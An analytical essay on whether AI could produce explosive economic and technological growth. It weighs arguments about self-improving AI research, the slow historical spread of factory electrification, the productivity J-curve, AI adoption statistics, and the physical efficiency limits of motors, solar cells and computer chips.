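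Growth in physical output is an imperfect guide to practical returns. Binder measures quantities of goods rather than GDP because the prices of those goods would collapse as machines made more of them. Houses, cars and medicines could become very cheap while a human carer or live singer became relatively expensive. People would have many more goods, but total output measured in money might rise far less than the number of factories.

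In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) separately reached a similar speed limit, arguing that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with present physical technology. They think an earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers, could alone raise physical output tenfold within a few years. That is a bolder claim than Binder's, because people would still be doing the physical work. Better instructions can make a builder or machinist more productive, but a tenfold gain would be possible only if present methods waste about 90% of each worker's time or effort, or if workers had much better tools.

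### A century of progress in a decade

The growth Binder describes comes from making more of what already exists. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse focus mainly on new technology. They argue that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less.

Their argument starts from how fast the supply of research labour could grow. The number of human researchers rises by a few per cent a year, while AI's capacity grows with better chips, more chips and more efficient software. Once AI could do as much research as people do, this growth would be like multiplying the number of researchers in the world every year. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, an essay by a colleague of theirs, notes that tripling each year would give a nearly 60,000-fold increase in a decade, and describes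 that rate as far slower than current trends.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady. If that continued, a rough calculation suggests that a century of ordinary progress would take about 3,900 times the research people now do in a year. If AI began by doing as much research as everyone does today and tripled its effort each year, it would complete that total in about seven and a half years. If it began with a tenth as much, it would need a little under ten years.

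The falling productivity of research does not refute the claim. The weaker assumption is that progress depends only on the total amount of research, however quickly researchers do it. Extra researchers cannot shorten a five-year drug trial, and they may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same laboratories and telescopes. Mathematics and software could probably advance much faster than medicine, so the average rate of progress would depend heavily on the fields included.

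A century of technological progress also differs from a century of economic growth, although *The Coming Intelligence Explosion* treats the two as much the same. At 2% a year, output per person rises about sevenfold in a century. A sevenfold rise in ten years would take growth of about 22% a year, and people would have to build and install the new technology as fast as AI invented it. Binder's robots would help, so the strongest version of the case needs AI to automate both research and production.

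### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

The process could begin in AI research itself, because better AI can help design the next system. Whether this speeds up or fades depends on how much each improvement adds to research compared with how much harder the next one is to find.

Each doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip has taken about 14% more research than the last. If AI did all the research and each doubling also doubled its research capacity, the next doubling would take 57% as long as the last. After a doubling that took two years, the next would take about 14 months and the one after that about eight, and the pace would keep increasing until chips came near their physical limits or factories could not keep up. If each doubling instead took more than twice as much research as the one before, progress would slow down even with AI doing all the research.

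Real chip design did not speed up in this way because people still did much of the research. AI development may be starting to differ. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. The AI company Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

The figure comes from Anthropic itself, and it measures who writes the code, which is a poor guide to the speed of research. If programming took up 40% of researchers' time and AI did all of it instantly, research could go at most about 1.7 times as fast, because people would still have to choose which experiments to run, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results. The actual gain would be smaller if researchers spent much of the saved time checking the AI's code, or larger if easier coding let them try experiments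 they would once have thought too much trouble.

Binder writes that his attempts to automate his own job have failed and that current systems are not close to AGI. AI can therefore be speeding up AI research without yet being able to sustain that acceleration on its own. There would be better evidence that it could if improvements kept arriving faster while companies held their research staff and computing power constant. That is hard to observe from outside because companies have been rapidly increasing their computing power.

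## The case that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did

Even if AI speeds up its own development, people benefit from better AI only when they use it, and they may take decades to use it well. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, and by "normal" they mean that people and institutions will absorb it gradually and stay in control of it, as they did with other powerful technologies.

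### From a better model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that people often conflate as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, while diffusion may also require new laws, habits and ways of organising firms. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, Narayanan uses software as an example. The language model comes first, followed by a code editor built on it. Individuals then use the editor to make simple apps, and eventually software is tailored closely to each person.

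Rapid progress at one stage doesn't guarantee rapid progress at the next. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving supplied better data. But this took over twenty years, because developers could not put unsafe cars on the road and use the crashes as training data.

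Products can also fail once people use them. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this largely to safety, because simple models are easier to check. Another possible reason is that newer methods are little better at predicting such things, so organisations had little to gain by switching.

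In less dangerous work, they expect the main delay to come from organisations. Much of what a firm knows is in its employees' heads, so an AI system cannot learn it from documents, and firms may refuse to share private data. Each industry, and sometimes each firm, therefore has to work out for itself how to use AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics later in 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. One critic, the writer Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman by improving itself. He was surprised that they had barely discussed self-improvement. They replied that the main limits lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by redesigning itself. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

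In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Fukuyama describes a similar obstacle in poor cities without clean water. Engineers know how to build a good water system, but residents resist higher charges, water workers fear for their jobs, and armed gangs make money by reselling water. More intelligence would not remove these conflicts, though new technology can sometimes avoid them. Mobile phones, for example, reached many people whom governments had failed to supply with landlines.

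On this view, an AI model's performance, whether disappointing or spectacular, is weak evidence of how soon AI will change the economy. Testing the argument therefore requires evidence about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect 2027 to look much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045.

### How electricity changed factories

Their main historical example comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which the economist Paul David tried to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. He compared them with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, whose value in factories had also taken decades to appear.

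Thomas Edison's first central generating stations opened in the early 1880s, mainly to supply lighting. Most electric motors had less than one horsepower, too little for factory work, until better ones arrived in 1885. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, calculates that motors still supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the decade.

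*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains how factories worked before electric motors. One steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. A breakdown could stop the whole factory. Workers had to place machines in rows beneath the shafts, whatever order the work required.

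The first factories to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. This was convenient if the mill could get cheap power from a distant river, but it did not change how people worked. It could not save much money either, because energy was usually only 0.5–3% of a product's cost. Later factories gave each group of machines its own motor and typically cut their coal use by 20–25%, which still saved less than 1% of total costs.

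The large gains came from putting a separate motor on every machine. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move them easily and stop one without stopping the rest. With no shafts overhead, cranes could carry materials across the room. Factories no longer needed strong walls to hold up the shafts, so firms could build light, single-storey plants. Devine quotes an engineering professor who reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The figures came from manufacturers who had already electrified, so they may exaggerate the typical gain, but they are far larger than any possible saving on coal.

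A factory that gave each machine its own motor often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as one where groups of machines shared motors. Each separate motor had to meet its machine's peak demand, whereas a shared motor only had to meet the average demand of its group. To get the full benefit of separate motors, the factory's owner also needed a new building, a new layout and workers with different training.

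David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay in electrifying factories mainly to existing buildings that still worked well enough, since replacing them to gain a better layout rarely paid. Electricity from central power stations also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914. Firms then built many new plants during the investment boom of the 1920s, and electric motors' share of factory power rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades, grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

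Electricity was only one cause of the factory boom. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher in real terms than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to reorganise work and hire more carefully. Henry Ford's mass-production methods were spreading at the same time. Because the boom needed all of these changes together, it is a poor basis for predicting exactly how long AI will take.

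Electric motors provided less than 5% of factories' driving power in 1899 and only 25% in 1909. Narayanan and Kapoor write that dynamos were everywhere except in the productivity statistics for nearly 40 years, but for most of that time productivity failed to rise partly because most factories had not yet electrified. Firms today can get a chatbot without waiting for anyone to build a power station or improve a motor, though they may still need years to reorganise their work around it.

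David argues that computers spread about as fast as the electric motors that drove individual machines and groups of machines. The motors' share of factory power grew by about 26% a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers' share of the services that American firms got from their equipment grew at almost the same rate from 1979 to 1997. The match is less exact than it looks, because his figures for computers after 1992 are extrapolated.

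### The productivity J-curve

While a firm reorganises, its productivity can appear to fall. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Staff who redesign procedures, clean up data or train colleagues are making something valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low during this work, and its measured growth afterwards is too high.

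A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the firm's work around AI. In the third year they return to ordinary work, and the new methods make everyone 15% more productive.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning the firm | Measured output | Output if redesign work counts at cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
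| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $11.5 million | $11.5 million |

Measured output per worker falls by 10% in the first year and then rises by 28% in the third, while the true changes are zero and 15%. The firm gave up $2 million of goods to get that 15% gain.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that the level of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than official figures showed, once hidden investment related to computers is counted. The estimate is uncertain because they inferred the size of that investment partly from firms' stock-market values, which also reflect market power and investors' optimism.

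The J-curve explains how a useful technology can look useless at first, but a useless one would look the same. In the example, the figures for the first two years would have been identical if the redesign had failed. American productivity has also grown quite quickly since 2019, so any dip from AI must be small enough for other growth to hide it. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, suggesting that growth may continue at a modest rate before it speeds up.

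Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft Research think most organisations now use AI much as early factories used a single large motor. An employee can draft a document faster, but the document still has to go through the same approvals. They expect much larger gains when firms rebuild whole processes around AI, and think this has begun in software development.

### Whether technologies now spread faster

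In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the wait was shorter for newer technologies. In most countries, it was much shorter for mobile phones and the internet than for steamships and railways.

These lags mainly measure when a technology arrives in a country, not when most people use it. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how heavily they used them.

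Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction for AI. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But most people used AI so little that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. The corresponding estimated rise in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875%, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time on the work it assisted.

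They add that AI may have spread more slowly than personal computers, after adjusting for intensity of use and the high price of a computer. This is only a possibility, because they give no figures for hours of computer use. A computer also cost thousands of dollars, and AI may spread quickly precisely because people can try it for free.

### How widely people and firms use AI

More recent figures show continued growth, but they also measure different things. The US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms originally asked whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% two years later. The share jumped to around 18% when the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, including marketing and accounting, but much of that jump came from the change in wording. The share answering yes to the new question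 then rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026.

If adoption continued at that pace along an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, the share of firms using AI would rise from a quarter to half in about three years. Electric motors took about ten years to go from a quarter to half of factory power. This suggests that AI is spreading faster, but the difference in measures favours AI. The Census survey counts a firm that uses AI only to write advertisements the same as one that has rebuilt all its work around AI, whereas a factory with one small motor added very little to electric motors' share of factory power.

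User numbers have the same weakness. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, or about a tenth of the world's population, but someone who asks one question a week counts as a user.

Revenue is a better measure of how intensively businesses use AI, because they generally pay more when they use more. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and press reports in August 2026 put it above $40 billion. Reuters reported the same month, citing one source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. The two companies' combined revenue is roughly 0.1% of world output, so AI spending is growing very fast from a small base. Revenue doesn't measure how much customers benefit, since a failed experiment adds as much to it as an equally expensive project that doubles a firm's output.

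### Whether AI can avoid the usual delays

The main reply to the slow-spread view is that AI can avoid several things that delayed electricity. It reaches users over networks and devices that already exist. A company can also improve its AI for every customer at once, while a factory owner who wanted a better motor had to buy and install it. User numbers support this part of the reply well, but they measure how quickly people can get AI and are weak evidence of how quickly firms can change.

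AI might also help with its own installation. It could write the software that connects it to a firm's old systems, read the firm's manuals and train its staff. If it became good enough to do a whole job, a manager could brief it much like a new employee, without redesigning the office first. The evidence for this is weaker. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere to adapt its systems to their work. This suggests that installation still needed a good deal of human help in 2025, though later systems may need less. Revenue could rise whether AI is reducing the need for that help or companies are simply hiring more people to provide it.

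New firms could avoid this problem because they have no old procedures to replace. Rothschild and colleagues argue that established firms have the money to rebuild but little incentive to disrupt themselves, while newer firms have the incentive but less money. They expect competition to force the change once a newcomer shows that a rebuilt process works. Electrification suggests that this can still be slow. Some firms designed factories around electric power in the 1890s, but older factories survived for decades. An AI firm might grow faster because it can rent computing power instead of building a plant. This advantage is much greater in software than in hospitals or water supply, where a newcomer also needs licences, buildings and public trust.

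*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. This is a fair objection to treating today's modest effects as evidence of slow change later. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting delay, such as safety testing and the need to reorganise work, because these could persist as AI improves.

Their argument depends more on AI's abilities than they suggest, though. They treat AI as a tool that people must learn to use, and expect people to move to new tasks as it takes over old ones. If AI could instead run most of a firm, the habits of the firm's human workers would matter much less, although regulators and customers could still slow it down. The headline adoption figures are a poor guide to whether this has begun. If ten people started a firm that used AI to do the work of a hundred, the Census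 count would rise by one, just as it would if an existing firm of a hundred people began using a chatbot to write its advertisements.

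## How close technologies are to physical limits

AI cannot design a machine that breaks the laws of physics. If most machines were already near their physical limits, better engineering could improve them only slightly, as Vinding argued from the high efficiency of electric motors. Engineers can calculate how much room for improvement many technologies have, and it ranges from about 1% for a good industrial motor to a factor of millions for computing.

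### Machines, materials and signals

*Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency* (Paoli and Cullen, 2019) estimates efficiency limits for the main devices that turn fuel or electricity into motion, heat and light. The estimates allow for losses that no design could avoid, but ignore costs and the shortcomings of present manufacturing. The rows for motors, engines and lamps use these figures.

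| Technology | Best performance | Ceiling | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial electric motors | 96.8% efficient | about 98% | 1.01 |
| Industrial gas turbines | 43% efficient | 59–62% | 1.4 |
| Car petrol engines | 36.5% efficient | 56–62% | 1.5–1.7 |
| LED lamps | 107 lumens per watt (2015) | 284–350 | 2.7–3.3 |
| Silicon solar cells | 28.1% efficient | 33.7% for any single material | 1.2 |
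| Two-layer solar cells | 35.5% efficient | 43% | 1.2 |
| Iron and aluminium production | about twice the minimum energy | minimum chemical energy | about 2 |
| Signals in glass fibre | 200,000 km per second | 300,000 km per second | 1.5 |
| Conventional computer chips | 1.4 trillion operations per joule (2023) | about 290 trillion | about 200 |
| Any chip that erases data | about 10 trillion operations per joule (2025) | about 30 million trillion | about 3 million |

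A motor cannot deliver more energy than it draws, and friction and electrical resistance always waste a little. For motors in shops and offices, Paoli and Cullen's figures put the efficiency of the best model on sale above the limit, which is impossible. The errors in their figures are evidently about as large as the gap between the best model and the limit, but the gap is tiny either way.

Engines that burn fuel have a lower ceiling, because heat does work only as it flows from something hot to something cold, and some of it must end up on the cold side. The largest share of the heat that any engine can turn into work is

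$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

where both temperatures are in kelvin. The physicist Tom Murphy gives an example in Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?*. An engine running between 1,500 K and room temperature could be at most 80% efficient. Real engines also lose heat through their walls and exhaust, so Paoli and Cullen put the practical limit nearer 60%, and reaching it would take materials that are not yet available. Large power stations already pass 60% by using a gas turbine's exhaust to drive a steam turbine as well, so the ceiling for one machine is not always the ceiling for the task.

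The maximum efficiency of a lamp depends partly on which mix of colours people accept as white, because lumens measure how bright light looks to the human eye, which sees green best. Murphy's limit for daylight-coloured light is 251 lumens per watt, lower than Paoli and Cullen's. The best lamp in their comparison dates from 2015, and some household bulbs now give about 210 lumens per watt, so the remaining possible improvement is probably less than a factor of two.

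A solar cell made of one material can't absorb light whose energy is too low, and it loses some of the energy of the light it does absorb as heat. These losses cap its efficiency at 33.7%. The limit for silicon is a little over 29%, and PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* (2026) gives the record for a silicon cell as 28.13%. A tandem cell adds a second layer to catch light that the first uses badly. The manufacturer LONGi reached 35.5% with a silicon-perovskite tandem cell in July 2026, according to pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026). Both records are for cells, and LONGi's best complete tandem panel is 31.4% efficient.

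The metal in iron and aluminium ores is bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes a minimum amount of energy whatever the method. Binder reports that the best plants use about twice this minimum and that the ratio has barely changed in decades. Room for improvement does not guarantee progress. Titanium production uses far more energy than the minimum, but every attempt to replace the present process has failed.

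No signal can travel faster than light does in a vacuum, and light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed. A message from New York to London therefore takes at least 28 milliseconds by fibre and could never take less than about 19. In the 1860s a letter took more than a week by ship. Almost all the possible gain in speed has already happened, although companies can still carry more data by laying more fibre.

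Paoli and Cullen also calculated that the United Kingdom could have had the same heat, light and movement in 2013 with 25% less energy if every device had run at its limit. The best devices already on sale would have saved about 16%, so nearly two-thirds of the gain needed no further invention. The estimate leaves out power stations, as well as insulation and the shape of vehicles, where more savings are possible.

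### How much further chips can improve

Computing has much more headroom. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimated the limit for conventional silicon chips on behalf of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They split the energy of each calculation into two parts:

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2$$

The first part is the energy of one transistor switch ($Q_S$) times the number of switches per calculation ($N_T$). The second is the energy that charges the wires between transistors, which depends on their capacitance per metre ($C_L$), average length ($L$) and number ($N$), and on the voltage ($V$).

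Nobody knows how low these quantities could go, so Ho and colleagues gave each a range and ran many calculations with values drawn at random from those ranges. The middle result was about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, then a leading AI chip. Their likely range of 50 to 1,000 times covers only about one standard deviation either way, so the true figure could easily lie outside it. Their model also leaves out the current that leaks through idle transistors, and including it would lower the estimated limit.

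*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a much tighter limit of about 100 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per operation. The H100 uses about 700, which would leave room for only a sevenfold gain in efficiency. But one of the two sources the paper cites for this limit is Ho and colleagues, whose middle estimate works out to about 3.4 femtojoules. Their figure is better supported, though it is still a first attempt.

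Chipmakers have passed some supposed limits. By a standard rule of optics, the 193-nanometre light in their machines should not have been able to print details smaller than about 69 nanometres. Markov's *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* describes how engineers altered the patterns to compensate for the blurring, which let them use the same light for the 14-nanometre generation of chips. Chipmakers did not overcome other obstacles, and processors that the industry had expected to run at 10 gigahertz ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

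A different kind of computer might do far better than a conventional chip, but most designs would still have to release some heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, must release a minimum amount of heat, which is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. A computer that adds two numbers and keeps only the sum has lost information, because many pairs of numbers give the same sum. The lost information ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

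*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, assumes that a simple calculation erases about ten bits. On that assumption, chips could become about three million times as efficient as they were in 2025, a gain of a little over six orders of magnitude. Together with Epoch's figure, this gives the paper's range of two to six orders of magnitude for improvements in chip technology.

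Estimates of how close computing is to Landauer's minimum, the least energy needed to erase a bit, depend heavily on how many bits are assumed to be erased. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) treats comparisons between calculations and erased bits as only qualitative, because one calculation changes many bits inside the chip. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a modern logic gate uses a thousand to a million times Landauer's minimum each time it switches. The same paper puts AI hardware $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$ times above the minimum for each token, a word or part of a word that a chatbot produces. But that minimum assumes erasing only about a dozen bits per token, although producing one takes around a trillion calculations.

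Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy than this limit. Researchers have built small reversible circuits that work at extremely low temperatures, but Markov notes that they do not seem to work at larger sizes.

### How much further AI software could improve

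Davidson and colleagues expect larger gains from software than from chips. They measure progress in effective compute, where halving the computing a program needs for the same result counts as much as doubling the number of chips. They estimate that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude.

One estimate of how much AI software could improve starts from the human brain, which it assumes performs about $10^{24}$ operations in a lifetime of learning. It assumed that GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would need about $10^{29}$ operations to train. If the operations were equally useful, the model would be 100,000 times less efficient than a person, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. The estimate adds another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because the brain is not the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives studying,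 could learn from better material, and have brains that evolved under biological constraints. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

Davidson and colleagues call the paper a rough research note, and their range spans a factor of 100 million. If they had expected GPT-6 to need ten times as much computing, their estimate of the headroom would have been ten times larger, though no physical limit would have changed. The extra 4 to 12 orders of magnitude are mostly a judgement about how much better than a brain a learner could be. No known law sets a minimum amount of computing for learning chemistry or French, so the software estimate is much less certain than the one for conventional chips. It is strong evidence that today's AI is far from the most efficient possible, but it doesn't reliably show how far.

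### Why a ceiling on efficiency need not cap the gains

Besides efficiency, people care about a machine's cost, how quickly builders can install it and how many they can have. Sometimes a different machine can do the same job. Murphy compares a petrol engine that is 20% efficient with a battery and electric motor that together reach 70%. The electric system's advantage nearly disappears if its electricity comes from a fossil-fuel power station, which lowers overall efficiency to about 25%, but remains if the electricity comes from solar panels. Gas boilers are almost as efficient as they can be, but a heat pump can deliver several units of heat for each unit of electricity by moving heat indoors from outside.

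The amount of energy a task uses also limits how much energy better technology can save. Murphy calculates that if perfect heat pumps replaced the furnaces and water heaters that use about 10% of America's energy, the country's total energy use would fall by only 9%.

Binder's work on solar power shows how large a gain can come from building faster. A system's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate as much energy as its construction used, which is about a year for today's large solar farms. In an economy that ran entirely on these farms, the energy for new panels would have to come from existing ones, so the payback time would limit how fast the stock of panels could grow.

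Most of the material in an ordinary solar panel is there to protect it outdoors for 25 years. An economy that doubled every few months would not need panels to last that long, so Binder designs one to last a year. It is a plastic film that unrolls across the ground and weighs about 100 grams per square metre, compared with more than 10 kilograms for a glass panel. Very thin layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well, generate the electricity. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and aluminium cables carry it up to 1,000 kilometres.

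With present methods of making materials, building the whole system would take about 900,000 joules for each watt of average power. A watt is one joule per second, so the system would produce as much energy as its construction used in 900,000 seconds, or about ten days. If industry could also make every material with the least energy that chemistry allows, this time would fall to about three and a half days. Using less material therefore shortens the time from a year to ten days, while reaching the chemical limits would shorten it only by a further factor of three.

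A short-lived system can replace itself with a small share of the energy it produces. If it lasts one year and takes ten days to produce the energy used to make it, replacement uses about 3% of its lifetime output. The figure is 4% for a panel that lasts 25 years and takes one year to produce the energy used to make it.

The factories take energy to build too. If the system grows at a rate $g$ per day, Binder's limit for the 1,000-kilometre version is

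$$g\,(10.4 + 154\,g) \le 1$$

The 10.4 is the payback time in days if building factories took no energy. The $154g$ term adds that energy, and it rises with the growth rate $g$ because faster growth gives each factory less time to make products over which to spread the energy used to build it. The highest possible $g$ is about 0.054, which means doubling every 13 days. Binder gets 16 days after including the time it takes to build factories and process materials. If factories needed as much equipment as today's, the 13-day doubling time would rise to 32 days.

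Nobody has built such a system. Binder assumes plenty of robot workers and very short delays between factories. The design needs perovskite panels that survive a year outdoors at a scale nobody has tried, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. Binder also used the AI model Claude to help design the system and estimate the factories' size and construction time, so those figures are less reliable than his data on existing industries.

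Raw materials could run short quickly. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out before the system reached 100 terawatts, about five and a half times the world's present energy use. A system that started as large as today's entire energy supply and doubled every 16 days would reach 100 terawatts in about six weeks. Binder thinks that seawater could supply more iodine and that other designs could avoid caesium.

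Faster energy production would not make the whole economy double in weeks. In Binder's model of present industry, free energy would cut the shortest doubling time only from seven months to about five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder's solar design is good evidence that an efficiency ceiling need not stop rapid building, but only a rough guide to the speed.

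### Medicine and ageing

No one can calculate a physical limit for medicine as a whole. Some individual measures do have limits, since a vaccine cannot protect more than 100% of the people who receive it, and rich countries have already prevented most of the infant deaths that were common in 1900. But no known physical law sets a maximum human lifespan. A living body takes in energy and can use it for repair, so the tendency of ordered things to decay does not prove that a maximum exists. The oldest person on reliable record lived to 122, while bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years.

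The possible gains from treating ageing are therefore very uncertain. People who expect shrinking returns cannot point to a limit that medicine is about to reach, as they can with motors. But huge gains would require effective treatments, which nobody has shown to exist, and a whale's long life does not show that doctors could safely make the same changes in a person.

### The limits to endless growth

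Physics rules out growth that continues for ever. *Limits to economic growth* (Murphy, 2022) considers what would happen if the world's energy use, now about 18 terawatts, kept growing by 2.3% a year, which is close to its past rate. Energy use would then grow tenfold every century. In about 400 years the world would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and in 1,300 years the Sun's entire output. After another 1,100 years it would need the output of every star in the Milky Way, although even light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

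Waste heat would become a problem even if people found other sources of energy. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and if energy use kept growing at the same rate, this heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. This applies to sources such as nuclear fusion, which add heat to the planet. Solar panels on the ground mostly use energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway, so the supply of sunlight would limit their growth before waste heat did.

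Murphy offers these figures to show that the trend cannot last, not as a forecast. They have little bearing on ordinary growth in this century, because at 2.3% a year the world would use about 100 terawatts in 2100, less than a thousandth of the sunlight reaching the Earth. But if growth became explosive, at 30% a year, energy use would grow 10,000-fold and reach the same limit in about 35 years. Binder's panels could supply about 330 times present energy use if they covered all the land on Earth, and energy use growing at 30% a year would reach that level in about 22 years. Physical limits could therefore end explosive growth within decades, but they would allow an enormous increase first.

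Murphy also argues that the economy cannot keep growing for long once energy use stops growing. If all further growth came from services, food and energy would become a tiny share of spending, and he finds it absurd that vital goods in limited supply could be almost free. This argument is weaker than his physics, because farming has shrunk to about 1% of output in the United States without holding back the rest of the economy. Scarcity could still stop the share of spending on physical goods from falling further, but the minimum share Murphy assumes is arbitrary, so he cannot show when growth would end.

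The ultimate limit on computing is even further away. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd uses a result from quantum mechanics that a system with energy $E$ can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ operations per second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. The energy in one kilogram of matter would allow about $5 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. To use all of it, the computer would have to be a plasma at around a billion degrees, and correcting its errors could take about as much power as the Sun produces. Lloyd estimates that ordinary matter could manage about $10^{40}$ operations per second, still far more than any present machine.

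Clark (2000) quotes Lloyd as saying that reaching the higher limit would take 250 years of progress at the pace of Moore's Law. Lloyd thought that pace was highly unlikely to last. Markov (2014) considers such limits too loose to constrain practical computers. At the time, the chip industry expected Moore's Law to last only another 10 to 20 years because of engineering problems and cost.

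## What greater intelligence can and cannot achieve

Physics leaves room for much better computers and perhaps much better medicine, but someone still has to find the improvements, and something other than a shortage of clever ideas may delay them. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks what would limit progress if intelligence became plentiful. He thinks extra intelligence could be wasted, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

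### What runs short when intelligence is plentiful

Amodei assumes an AI that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies. He thinks its effect would fall between transforming the world within days and adding very little. He lists five limits on what it could do, and thinks intelligence could loosen some of them over time.

| Limit | Example | How it might weaken |
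|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Tests on cells in a dish could replace some animal experiments |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have too few measurements to choose between their theories | AI could help to build a bigger particle accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict far ahead how three bodies will orbit one another | Better tools can get round some complexity, but not chaos |
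| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, and habits that people won't change | Better trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | They don't |

Amodei's boldest guess is that such an AI would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year that gives them a new way to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He thinks these discoveries drive more than half of progress in the field, and that AI could make them ten times as often. He thinks this is possible because a few people make most of them, often on small budgets, and because many could have come years earlier. CRISPR, for example, comes from a bacterial defence system known since the 1980s, but biologists took another 25 years to turn it into a tool.

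CRISPR supports him only partly, because even a cleverer biologist in 1990 would have lacked the data. Biologists had seen the repeated stretches of DNA in the 1980s but did not know what they were for. They had to sequence many viruses before anyone could notice the matches between viral and bacterial DNA that suggested a defence system, and then they had to test the idea on living bacteria.

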